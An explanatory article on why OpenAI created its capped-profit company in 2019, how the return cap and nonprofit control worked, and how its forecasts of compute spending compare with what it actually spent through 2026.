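# OpenAI LP in 2019: the forecast of billions for compute, the cap on returns, and how both turned out

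## Why OpenAI concluded that it needed billions, 2015 to early 2019

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory funded by donations. In March 2019 it set up OpenAI LP, a company that could take money from investors but limited how much they could earn. OpenAI said it did this because it would need billions of dollars in the coming years. Most of the thinking behind that forecast dates from 2017 and 2018, when the laboratory's leaders changed their minds about what drives progress in AI.

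OpenAI aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". It builds neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values. The learning phase, called training, produces a model, and running that model to answer users is called inference. Both use compute, or computing power, which researchers usually measure in arithmetic operations. Most of that compute comes from GPUs, graphics chips that also suit neural networks because they do many calculations at once.

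### The first donations

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, and Sam Altman, who co-chaired the nonprofit with Elon Musk, planned to raise $100 million, according to the blog post *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024). Musk thought the figure would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, so he told Brockman to announce $1 billion and offered to cover whatever other donors did not. *Introducing OpenAI*, the founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015), put the commitments at $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction of this in the next few years".

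The nonprofit received $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, according to OpenAI (2024) in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*. Cloud companies added computing credits and discounts: $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft and Google. Together, the cash and computing support came to roughly $240 million, about a quarter of the $1 billion announced.

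OpenAI's founders first imagined a laboratory with no obvious need for billions. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to Musk in February 2016 that AI lacked key ideas, which come from top people, and that massive clusters of machines "play a less important role". Sixteen months later, he was arguing nearly the opposite.

### The emails of 2017 and 2018

In March and December 2024, while Musk was suing it, OpenAI published most of the emails that document the change, to show that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company. The rest come from court filings, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* marks the source of each email. The emails were written at the time, but OpenAI chose the ones it published to help its case, and it wrote the captions around them seven years later.

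On 12 June 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a progress update, which OpenAI (2024) reproduced in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. He wrote that compute can be used to run many experiments in parallel or one big experiment quickly, and he credited big, fast experiments with 95% of progress. In the past a large cluster had only helped with running many experiments at once, so Google could run more experiments than a university but not bigger ones, and its machines gave it no great advantage. Then several research groups worked out how to use hundreds of GPUs and ordinary processors on a single experiment, which could be a hundred times larger than one machine could manage in the same time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a competitive laboratory needed had grown 10 to 100 times.

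His evidence came from OpenAI's own project to train software to play Dota 2, a team video game. Even for a simplified version with one player on each side, every experiment already took more than 1,000 processor cores. The full five-against-five game would need experiments at least ten times larger. Sutskever wanted ten times as many GPUs within one or two months. Musk replied the next morning that they should find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

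A month later, on 12 July, Sutskever put numbers to the argument. He wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. He attributed this mainly to how researchers work. If an experiment runs longer, they can't keep it all in their heads, and if it runs shorter, they use a bigger model. The amount of computation a laboratory's hardware can do in those ten days therefore limits which breakthroughs are possible. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and he guessed that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had around 100,000.

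He asked for 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Hardware spending would have to grow exponentially after that, but he had reason to believe that "AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". That upper limit is about 800 times the price of the purchase he was asking for, and the email contains no calculation to support it.

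Sutskever expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for the next four to five years, which compounds to between 10,000 and 100,000 times. At that rate, $10 billion would have bought a vast amount of computing power, but hardware improved far more slowly. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) used a growth rate for GPU performance per dollar of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 38%, which compounds to a factor of five over five years. The comparison is rough, because that rate leaves out one-off gains from chips that calculate at lower precision, and Sutskever was writing about speed, not price. Still, no reasonable adjustment closes a gap of that size. Since 2023 the improvement has been 49% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, revised in November 2026.

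The 7-to-10-day rule did not hold either, but that error worked in OpenAI's favor, because longer runs get more compute from the same chips. The length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.2 each year, according to a figure that Cottier and colleagues cite, and a 90-day run gets nine times as much compute as a ten-day run. Some of the email's other forecasts were too early, such as Sutskever's prediction that robotics would be "completely solved" by mid-2020.

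Nobody can judge whether the $10 billion figure was right until people agree that someone has built AGI, but it no longer looks large. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a single data center, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, at $35 billion.

In its March 2024 post, OpenAI said it realized in early 2017 that it would need "billions of dollars per year". The emails from 2017 are more tentative. Sutskever's $10 billion was a lifetime total for hardware. In August, Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, noted that Brockman and Sutskever leaned toward a first raise of $200 million to $1 billion, because the data center they needed would alone cost more than $100 million. Talks with Musk about a for-profit company collapsed in September over who would control it. Altman then told Zilis that Brockman and Sutskever believed a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions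 in donations, though he saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Both of Zilis's notes come from the court filings, not from OpenAI's selection of emails, so they are a useful check on OpenAI's later, simpler account.

By January 2018 the correspondence was mostly about how OpenAI compared with Google. Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, pointed out that DeepMind, Google's other AI laboratory, had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding compute. He doubted that OpenAI could raise money on that scale the way it was going about it, and proposed attaching it to Tesla. Brockman still hoped OpenAI could stay a nonprofit, but he reported that the people he was approaching had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

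Musk left the board in February 2018. On 17 December Altman wrote to him that OpenAI should have enough money for about two more years, even with aggressive growth. Nine days later Musk wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

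### "AI and Compute" and what it implied

In May 2018, while its leaders were arguing about money in private, OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. It estimated how much compute had gone into training 15 well-known systems, and the estimates could be used to work out a budget. Where a system's paper gave enough detail, Amodei and Hernandez counted the arithmetic operations in the training run. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the training time and by an assumed rate of use, usually a third of the chips' maximum. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

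Between AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017, the compute used in the largest training runs rose about 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Better chips explained part of the rise, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and agreeing to pay for them. Amodei and Hernandez believed that the largest runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. They expected cost to end the trend eventually, but thought it could continue for several more years because companies were already buying far larger fleets of chips for inference and could use them for training instead.

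OpenAI attached no dollar forecast to the analysis, but one can be calculated from it. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows by a factor of 2^(12/3.4), or about 11.5, each year. Spending grows more slowly than that because chips get cheaper. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated that the price of a given amount of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, which is a factor of 1.2 to 1.8 a year. Dividing 11.5 by those factors gives spending that grows between 6.5 and 9.5 times a year. At that pace, spending on hardware would rise 2,000-fold, from $5 million to $10 billion, in about three and a half to four years, reaching $10 billion between late 2021 and mid-2022.

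Carey quoted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, as saying that the hardware behind AlphaGo Zero had cost as much as $35 million, though other projects shared it. Starting the calculation from that price brings the date forward by only about a year. The calculation assumes that the length of a training run stays fixed, as Sutskever's ten-day rule would require, but longer runs would need fewer chips.

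Carey drew the opposite lesson from the same curve. Starting from the AlphaGo Zero experiment, which he estimated had cost about $10 million, he calculated when the trend would become unaffordable. If the largest technology companies could spend $20 billion on one experiment, they would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. If the United States government spent 1% of national income, as it had on the atomic bomb, it would reach its limit in 5 to 6 years. Yet Brockman had just told a committee of the House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five more years on proven hardware technology. Carey called that a bold prediction. Five more years of growth at 6.5 to 9.5 times a year would have meant buying roughly $60 billion to $390 billion of hardware for one training run in 2023.

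### What happened to the trend

The trend in OpenAI's chart broke almost immediately. In *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) added newer systems to the chart and found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Continuing the trend would have required a training run with around 100 times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at a cost of $200 million to $1.5 billion.

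*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 123 systems to offer an explanation for the steep growth that Amodei and Hernandez had found. In late 2015 a few rich companies began training models with far more compute than others used, starting with DeepMind's first AlphaGo. These models used two to three orders of magnitude more compute than the existing trend, and their compute then grew along a separate, slower trend. Amodei and Hernandez had fitted one line to 15 data points from both groups, which made a single jump look like sustained rapid growth. The large-scale group has only 16 members in the main analysis, and Sevilla and colleagues concede that its slower growth might be noise.

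The cost of training a model can be stated in two ways. The purchase price is what a laboratory pays for the chips, servers and networking. The amortized cost counts only the value that this equipment loses during a single training run, since the laboratory can use it again afterwards. For GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimate a purchase price of $800 million and an amortized cost of $40 million, including energy. Sutskever's $10 billion and the single-digit millions in *AI and Compute* are both purchase prices.

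| Source | What grew | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compute in the largest runs, 2012–2018 | 11.5x |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Compute, regular-scale models, 2010–2022 | 4.3x |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Compute, large-scale models, 2015–2022 | 2.3x |
| Epoch AI | Compute, frontier language models since 2020 | 5x |
| Cottier and colleagues | Amortized cost of a frontier run since 2016 | 2.4x |
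| Cottier and colleagues | Purchase price of the hardware for a run | 2.5x |
| Epoch AI | Training costs, estimate of November 2026 | 3.5x |

Growth in compute picked up again after the lull that Lyzhov noticed, and the newest estimate of cost growth is well above the 2024 one, but neither is close to the pace of 2018. If the purchase price of hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, it takes a little over eight years to rise from $5 million to $10 billion. That moves the date for reaching $10 billion from about 2022 to the second half of 2026.

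However, a laboratory's total spending on compute can reach billions long before any single training run costs that much. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million went into the final training runs of models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and basic research.

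## The March 2019 announcement: what it forecast and how the cap worked

OpenAI (2019) announced its new company on 11 March in a blog post titled *OpenAI LP*, signed by Brockman and Sutskever. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told TechCrunch that the laboratory had been discussing the idea with everyone involved for more than a year, so the talks had begun by about the time Musk left the board.

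### What OpenAI forecast

In one sentence of the post, OpenAI forecast that it would invest "billions of dollars in upcoming years" in large-scale cloud compute, attracting and keeping talent, and building AI supercomputers. It said it had decided to grow much faster than it had planned in 2015 because the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, as well as better algorithms.

This forecast is loose because it gives no total, end date, upper limit or split between machines and salaries. Taken literally, it fits spending of $500 billion as well as $2 billion over five or six years. It would have been wrong only if OpenAI had managed with much less.

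The post also leaves open what the money was needed for. But in a Reddit comment on the day of the announcement, which TechCrunch quoted, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI could not even stay at the cutting edge of research, "let alone" build AGI, without massively increasing its investment in compute. He told Wired that building AGI would require investing billions of dollars in computing.

*OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) reports that Altman went further that October, telling a conference in San Francisco that OpenAI would need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably". For comparison, Vanian noted that the charity United Way says it raises $4.6 billion every year. At that rate it would raise $46 billion in a decade, so if Altman meant lifetime totals, he was forecasting tens of billions. He may have meant a single year, or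 he may just have been speaking loosely.

OpenAI did not give a figure for its 2019 estimate until December 2024, when it recalled thinking it would have to raise "on the order of $10B to build AGI". "On the order of" usually means that the amount could be anything from about $3 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI's estimate included staff as well as compute, whereas the $10 billion in Sutskever's 2017 email was an upper limit for hardware alone.

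The number calls for some caution because OpenAI published it five years later, while arguing that it should replace capped returns with ordinary stock. It argued partly that it "once again" needed more capital than it had imagined, and a low early estimate supports that point. The 2019 post contains no such figure, but the 2017 email shows that OpenAI's leaders had already been thinking about sums of that size, so the recollection is believable.

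### Who controlled the company

OpenAI wrote that it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise enough capital and still serve its mission. It combined a for-profit company with a nonprofit and called the result a "capped-profit" company. The new company was a limited partnership based in Delaware, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches new company for funding safe artificial general intelligence*.

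In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners hold financial stakes without running it. OpenAI's investors and employees were the limited partners. The general partner was OpenAI GP LLC, which the nonprofit wholly owned, according to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020, the yearly filing American charities make to the tax authority. The nonprofit's board therefore had the final say.

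Most of the staff moved to the partnership, which employed around 100 people on AI capabilities, safety and policy. The nonprofit kept the educational programs and some policy initiatives. In 2020 it had 11 employees and received $2.7 million in contributions, down from $33.6 million the year before. In its filing it still listed that year's research, including GPT-3, among its own accomplishments, on the ground that it controlled the partnership.

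The company's first duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles. All investors and employees signed agreements that put this duty ahead of their own returns, even if it cost them their whole stake. Large purple boxes at the start of the paperwork drew attention to these terms. OpenAI said, for example, that it was willing to merge with another organization that shared its values to avoid a competitive race that would make safety hard to prioritize, even if investors then received less or nothing.

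Only a minority of board members could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Only members without stakes could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision about paying investors and employees.

The board had eight members in March 2019, so no more than three could hold stakes. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman did not, but his charitable foundation was one of the first investors. The post leaves open whether a foundation's investment counted as its founder's stake.

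The nonprofit had a practical reason to insist on control, because its tax exemption was at risk. In the 2020 filing, and again in its filing for 2021, OpenAI told the tax authority that it had protected the exemption by controlling the partnership and by requiring the partnership agreement to put charitable purposes ahead of maximizing the other partners' profits. These are OpenAI's own descriptions of the agreement, but a false statement to the tax authority is more serious than an optimistic blog post.

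### How the cap worked

OpenAI negotiated a cap in advance with each limited partner. A partner would receive its share of the company's returns up to that cap, and the nonprofit would receive everything above it. For first-round investors, OpenAI set the cap at 100 times their investment, which it called "commensurate with the risks in front of us".

The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* points out that the 100x cap applied only to the first round. Many people, including the post's author, later took it to be a rule for the whole company. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor rather than calculating them from its valuation. The author could not work out how the arrangement applied to employees.

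Khosla Ventures, Vinod Khosla's venture capital firm, is the best-documented case. It invested $50 million for 5% of the company, at a $1 billion valuation, according to *OpenAI's original VC bet* (Lazarus, 2026). The 100x cap limited its return to $5 billion. If its stake earned $8 billion, Khosla Ventures would keep $5 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $3 billion.

The cap would limit what Khosla Ventures received only if OpenAI became very successful. If the firm's 5% stake worked like an ordinary share of profits and later investors never diluted it, OpenAI would have to pay out $100 billion in total before Khosla Ventures reached its cap. If new investors reduced the stake to 2.5%, that threshold would rise to $200 billion.

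OpenAI raised just over $100 million in the first round, so it could owe those investors at least $10 billion. OpenAI later said it had expected to raise about that much to build AGI.

How generous a 100x cap is depends on how long investors have to wait. TechCrunch suggested a cap of 10x or 20x might have achieved many of the same goals. The table shows the compound yearly return for all three multiples, assuming investors receive the whole sum at the end.

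| Return multiple | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 58% a year | 26% a year | 12% a year |
| 20x | 82% a year | 35% a year | 16% a year |
| 100x | 151% a year | 58% a year | 26% a year |

An investor who reached the 100x cap would have earned 26% a year even if it took 20 years. But an investor in 2019 also had to consider the chance of getting nothing.

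The cap limits how much OpenAI pays out. Investors could value the company at $1 trillion without breaching any cap, because a higher valuation does not by itself trigger a payout. The cap does affect the price of a stake indirectly, since a sensible buyer would not pay more for a capped stake than the payouts still to come.

Khosla has said the investment was "almost impossible to diligence" because of OpenAI's unusual governance (Mathews, 2023, *Vinod Khosla details how much his venture firm had on the line*). It was twice as large as any other initial investment he had made in 40 years. According to Lazarus, he sent his investors a letter apologizing and saying he knew how "foolhardy" the deal looked.

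After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and put the firm's stake at risk, Khosla admitted that he had not worried enough about OpenAI's unusual governance. He said his firm, which supplied almost half of the first round, had invested without discussing the fact that the nonprofit's board, not Altman, was in charge, although OpenAI had taken care to highlight its control rules. He had relied on his relationship with Altman.

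### What else OpenAI said in the post

In the post, OpenAI said it expected the return multiple to be lower in future rounds as it made progress. Outsiders could not easily verify this, because the caps were private agreements. Kahn (2019) reported in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* that OpenAI declined to disclose the cap when Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019.

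OpenAI also expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees. It could owe the first investors $10 billion, and two orders of magnitude more than that is $1 trillion. The caps of later investors and employees would raise that figure. The forecast applied only if OpenAI built AGI, so a disappointing result short of AGI would not refute it.

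OpenAI believed that it could create the most value by "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". It had no settled plan for earning the returns it offered investors, and it hoped to work that out only after creating safe AGI, which nobody knew how to build.

OpenAI made some of these statements more firmly than others. Nonprofit control and the priority of the Charter were terms in signed agreements. OpenAI only "expected" the lower multiples and "hoped" for the delay in seeking returns. Its statement about focusing on research described what it believed "today", and in July Microsoft said it would become OpenAI's preferred partner for commercializing technology short of AGI. Brockman told Kahn that OpenAI remained free not to license any given technology.

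### The first reactions

TechCrunch reported concerns that the structure was "limited" in name only, since a $10 million investment would reach the cap only after returning $1 billion. It also recalled OpenAI's promise in its 2015 founding announcement to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A company that owed investors a return would have to consider that need.

Writers who followed the charity sector were harsher. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Human Centered Open AI Gives Up Nonprofit Status* (2019) called the capped-profit company "chimerical" and criticized OpenAI for switching sectors "willy-nilly". The headline overstates the change, because the nonprofit survived, kept its tax exemption and controlled the new company. But most of the staff had left the nonprofit, and it now depended on the company to carry out its mission.

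OpenAI responded to complaints about the size of the cap by saying that AGI, if it ever built it, was certain to be worth many times the cap, so most of the value would go to humanity. Kahn, who reported this response, pointed out that OpenAI could make Microsoft much richer in the meantime.

The two sides were mostly thinking about different futures. If OpenAI built AGI and returned $1 trillion, the first investors could take at most about $10 billion, or 1%, and the cap would have worked as OpenAI said it would. If OpenAI became only a very successful technology company, the first investors might never reach their caps and would do as well as ordinary shareholders. Anyone who thought AGI was decades away had good reason to think a 100x cap would not limit returns.

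It is harder to say whether a lower cap would have attracted the same money. Suppose an investor saw OpenAI as an all-or-nothing bet lasting ten years and wanted an average return of 10% a year, which multiplies the money by about 2.6. The bet would be worth making if the chance of reaching the cap was at least 2.6% with a 100x cap, 13% with a 20x cap, or 26% with a 10x cap. Khosla's apology letter suggests that even a willing investor thought success was unlikely, which supports OpenAI's case for a high multiple in the first round, but nobody has shown that it had to be as high as 100x.

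Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, described the argument among machine learning researchers the day after the announcement. OpenAI's defenders tended to think that AGI was a serious possibility in the near term, with a chance of at least 5% or so, and they saw the for-profit company as a necessary evil. They assumed that the critics had not understood this reasoning. Irpan thought the critics understood it but did not think OpenAI believed it, and took the talk of AGI as cover for a laboratory that needed money.

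Irpan cautiously accepted the new structure but took seriously one of the critics' worries, that if OpenAI could turn itself from a nonprofit into a capped-profit company, it could also raise the cap from 100x to 1000x later. OpenAI's announcement offered some protection, since board members with financial stakes could not vote where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. But it contained no promise to leave the caps alone, and OpenAI had written that it "may update our implementation as the world changes".

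## What OpenAI spent from 2019 to 2026, compared with the forecast

In July 2019, four months after OpenAI announced its new company, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it. Brockman said OpenAI would draw on the cash as needed and planned to spend it "in less than five years, and possibly much sooner", according to Silicon Republic's *Microsoft invests $1bn in OpenAI to develop Azure technologies* (2019). Vanian reported that Altman also said the money was cash, not credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. But OpenAI had agreed to run its projects only on Azure, so whatever it spent on cloud computing would go back to Microsoft.

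OpenAI almost certainly spent the $1 billion before Brockman's deadline of July 2024. The exact date is unclear, but the accounts that TechSpot summarizes imply costs of about $12.5 billion in 2024, or roughly $1 billion a month. A lawyer for Musk said Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. In 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development alone, or about $1 billion every five weeks.

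### Why OpenAI started selling products

When it accepted Microsoft's investment, OpenAI still hoped to avoid building products of its own. In its post about the deal, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it needed a lot of capital for computing power and that the most obvious way to cover the cost was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". It planned to license some of its technology instead.

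That plan lasted less than a year. In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to its language models, including GPT-3, through an API, a pay-per-use service that lets other companies' software send requests to a model. One reason it gave was that the revenue would help pay for research. OpenAI had to pay for computing every year, and nobody knew when AGI would arrive. The API also changed OpenAI's focus fairly little, because the company was selling the general-purpose models that its researchers were building anyway. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, was a much bigger change.

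Products brought in revenue, but they also added a cost that the 2019 forecast did not mention. Besides training and experiments, OpenAI had to pay for inference, the computing used to answer users' questions, including those from people on the free version. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion on inference in 2025, and that nearly half of it went on free users.

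### The figures by year

The most reliable figures come from audited accounts that the independent journalist Ed Zitron obtained. People familiar with the matter confirmed the 2025 figures to the Financial Times, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Testifying in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Brockman said that computing had cost OpenAI roughly $30 million in 2017 and that the company expected to spend $50 billion on it in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). Most of the other figures come from journalists' sources or from documents that OpenAI showed investors.

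| Period | Item | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Compute | About $30 million | Testified |
| 2024 | Compute for research and training | About $5 billion | Reported, partly estimated |
| 2024 | Compute for inference | $1.8 billion | Reported |
| 2024 | All research and development | $7.81 billion | Audited |
| 2024 | Total operating costs | About $12.5 billion | Calculated from the accounts |
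| 2025 | Compute for inference | About $8.8 billion | Estimated |
| 2025 | All research and development | $19.18 billion | Audited |
| 2025 | Total operating costs | About $34 billion | Audited |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Adjusted operating loss | $10.9 billion | Reported |
| 2026 | Compute | $50 billion | Testified, projected |
| 2026 | Cash burn | $45 billion | Reported, projected |
| 2027 | Cash burn | $40 billion | Reported, projected |

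OpenAI's total costs, which are its revenue plus its operating loss, were about $12.5 billion in 2024 and about $34 billion in 2025. The operating loss was $8.78 billion on revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024, and $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025. The net loss for 2025 was larger, at about $39 billion, but about $30 billion of that was an accounting charge rather than spending. The charge arose because OpenAI had to treat its investors' rights as a debt that grew with the company's value.

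OpenAI's spending in 2025 was probably close to its plan, although its total for the year looks far higher. According to *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025), the company told investors that summer that it expected to spend about $22 billion. The two totals probably measure different things. Without the accounting charge and other non-cash items, such as stock-based pay and Microsoft computing credits, the loss was about $8 billion. Adding that to revenue gives $21 billion, close to the planned amount.

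Costs rose again in 2026. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that third-quarter revenue reached $10 billion, almost 50% more than in the second quarter, but the adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. These figures imply costs of almost $21 billion for the quarter. Including stock-based pay, the operating loss was about $13.5 billion.

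The newest figures are from December 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) first reported that OpenAI expects its cash burn, the amount by which its cash spending exceeds its cash income, to reach $45 billion for the year, about 80% more than it had forecast. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) notes that OpenAI also expects revenue of about $35 billion. Together these figures suggest that it will spend roughly $80 billion in 2026, so Brockman's figure of $50 billion for compute is plausible.

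If he is right, spending on compute will have grown about 1,700-fold in nine years, from $30 million to $50 billion, or about 2.3-fold a year on average. The starting figure is the less reliable of the two, since Brockman gave only a round number nine years later, but an error there would make little difference to the annual rate. If OpenAI had spent $10 million in 2017, the growth would be 5,000-fold, or 2.6-fold a year.

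Both rates are close to the 2.4-fold yearly growth that Cottier and colleagues found in the cost of training a leading model, and far below the 6.5-fold to 9.5-fold yearly growth implied by OpenAI's 2018 chart. Even at 6.5-fold growth, $30 million would have become more than $600 trillion by 2026, several times the yearly output of the world economy.

### Research, final training runs and serving users

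Part of the 1,700-fold increase comes from running products. In 2017 OpenAI had no mass-market product, so nearly all its compute went on research. The $50 billion for 2026 also pays for running ChatGPT and the API. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho estimate that about 40% of compute went to inference in 2025. If that share is the same in 2026, research and training will take about $30 billion, which is 1,000 times the 2017 figure, or growth of about 2.2-fold a year.

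The best breakdown is for 2024. Epoch AI started from reports that OpenAI had spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. The reports also listed $1 billion a year for research compute, a cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch assumed this meant two years and counted $2 billion, which brought research and training compute to $5 billion. The reports drew on documents from September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. The estimate fits reasonably well with accounts that emerged later, which show that OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development. Compute would be about 64% of that.

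About a tenth of this money went into final training runs, and that amount is harder to estimate. Epoch assumed that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the low values gives $130 million and multiplying the high ones gives $1.2 billion, though the true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme.

It makes sense to count experiments but not inference when judging the 2019 forecast. OpenAI had forecast what it would need to invest to develop AGI, and experiments are part of that work even when they fail. Serving free users is closer to marketing, and Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho suspect that OpenAI included inference for those users in its reported marketing costs for the first half of 2025.

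### Contracts and targets for later years

OpenAI's planned spending is much larger than the spending in its accounts, and the plans have changed several times within a year. In November 2025 Smith reported that OpenAI had signed up to $1.4 trillion in computing commitments over eight years. By February 2026 it was aiming to spend roughly $600 billion on compute through 2030, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Hess (2026) reported in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* that OpenAI raised the projection to $750 billion in July. A presentation from the same month gave a figure of $856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

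Going from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion cut the total by more than half but the yearly average by only about a third, because the two figures cover different periods. The first averages $175 billion a year over eight years, and the second averages $120 billion a year over the five years from 2026 to 2030. The $856 billion in the July presentation averages $171 billion a year, close to the original average. Stan warns that this figure covers "infrastructure" as well as computing power, so part of the increase may come from a broader definition.

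These totals are a poor measure of what OpenAI has spent so far. *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*, by 鲍 and 张, reports that its contracts include $138 billion with Amazon over eight years and an extra $250 billion with Microsoft, for which OpenAI has disclosed no timetable. Partners are also paying for much of the construction, which is how OpenAI could raise its spending projection in July while lowering its expected cash burn for 2026 to 2030 from about $305 billion to $278 billion.

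### Testing the forecast

OpenAI's forecast of "billions of dollars in upcoming years" came true, though such an open-ended forecast was easy to meet. In 2024, five years after the announcement, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training alone, so the forecast holds even without counting the cost of running ChatGPT. OpenAI owned no significant amount of compute that year and used data centers owned by Microsoft, although the phrase "building AI supercomputers" suggests it would build its own.

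The two forecasts of $10 billion are harder to judge because both concern the cost of building AGI, and OpenAI has not formally said that it has built it. Its president, Brockman, has said so only as a personal opinion. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, he told reporters "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in which he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when asked whether this was a formal declaration. Gizmodo noted that Altman had said earlier in the year that AGI was "not a super useful term".

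The estimate that OpenAI would have to raise about $10 billion was much too low, whatever one's view of Astra. Microsoft's $13 billion had already passed it by 2023. *Scaling AI for everyone* (OpenAI, February 2026) announced another $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and by March the round had grown to $122 billion. Microsoft's money and this round add up to $135 billion, more than 13 times the estimate, without counting any other investor. OpenAI expects to spend five times the estimate on compute in 2026 alone.

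Some of that money paid for marketing and serving free users rather than for work toward AGI. But OpenAI spent $27 billion on research and development in 2024 and 2025 together, so the estimate was too low even without the other spending. It would have been about right only if OpenAI had built AGI by 2023.

Sutskever's 2017 email put the hardware for AGI at under $10 billion. He may have meant only the machines for the training run that finally produces AGI. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, its largest run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If the number was close to 100,000, the machines cost less than $10 billion unless each GPU, with its share of the servers and networking, cost $100,000 or more. That is a generous allowance, so anyone who accepts Brockman's view of Astra could argue that Sutskever was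 right.

If he meant all the hardware that OpenAI would need along the way, he was almost certainly wrong. If most of the $10.59 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft for research and development in 2025 was rent for computers, those computers were probably worth well over $10 billion. Had they cost less than $10 billion to buy, about a year's rent would have covered the purchase price, and renting them would have been a terrible deal. OpenAI also had other suppliers.

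### Did OpenAI need to spend this much?

A company that forecasts its own spending can make the forecast come true by spending the money. OpenAI's executives have described the spending as partly a choice. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said in November 2025 that OpenAI could break even if it wanted to, and Altman said he considered having too little computing power a bigger and more likely risk than having too much. OpenAI needed investors' money to spend this much, but their investment shows only that they believed the forecast.

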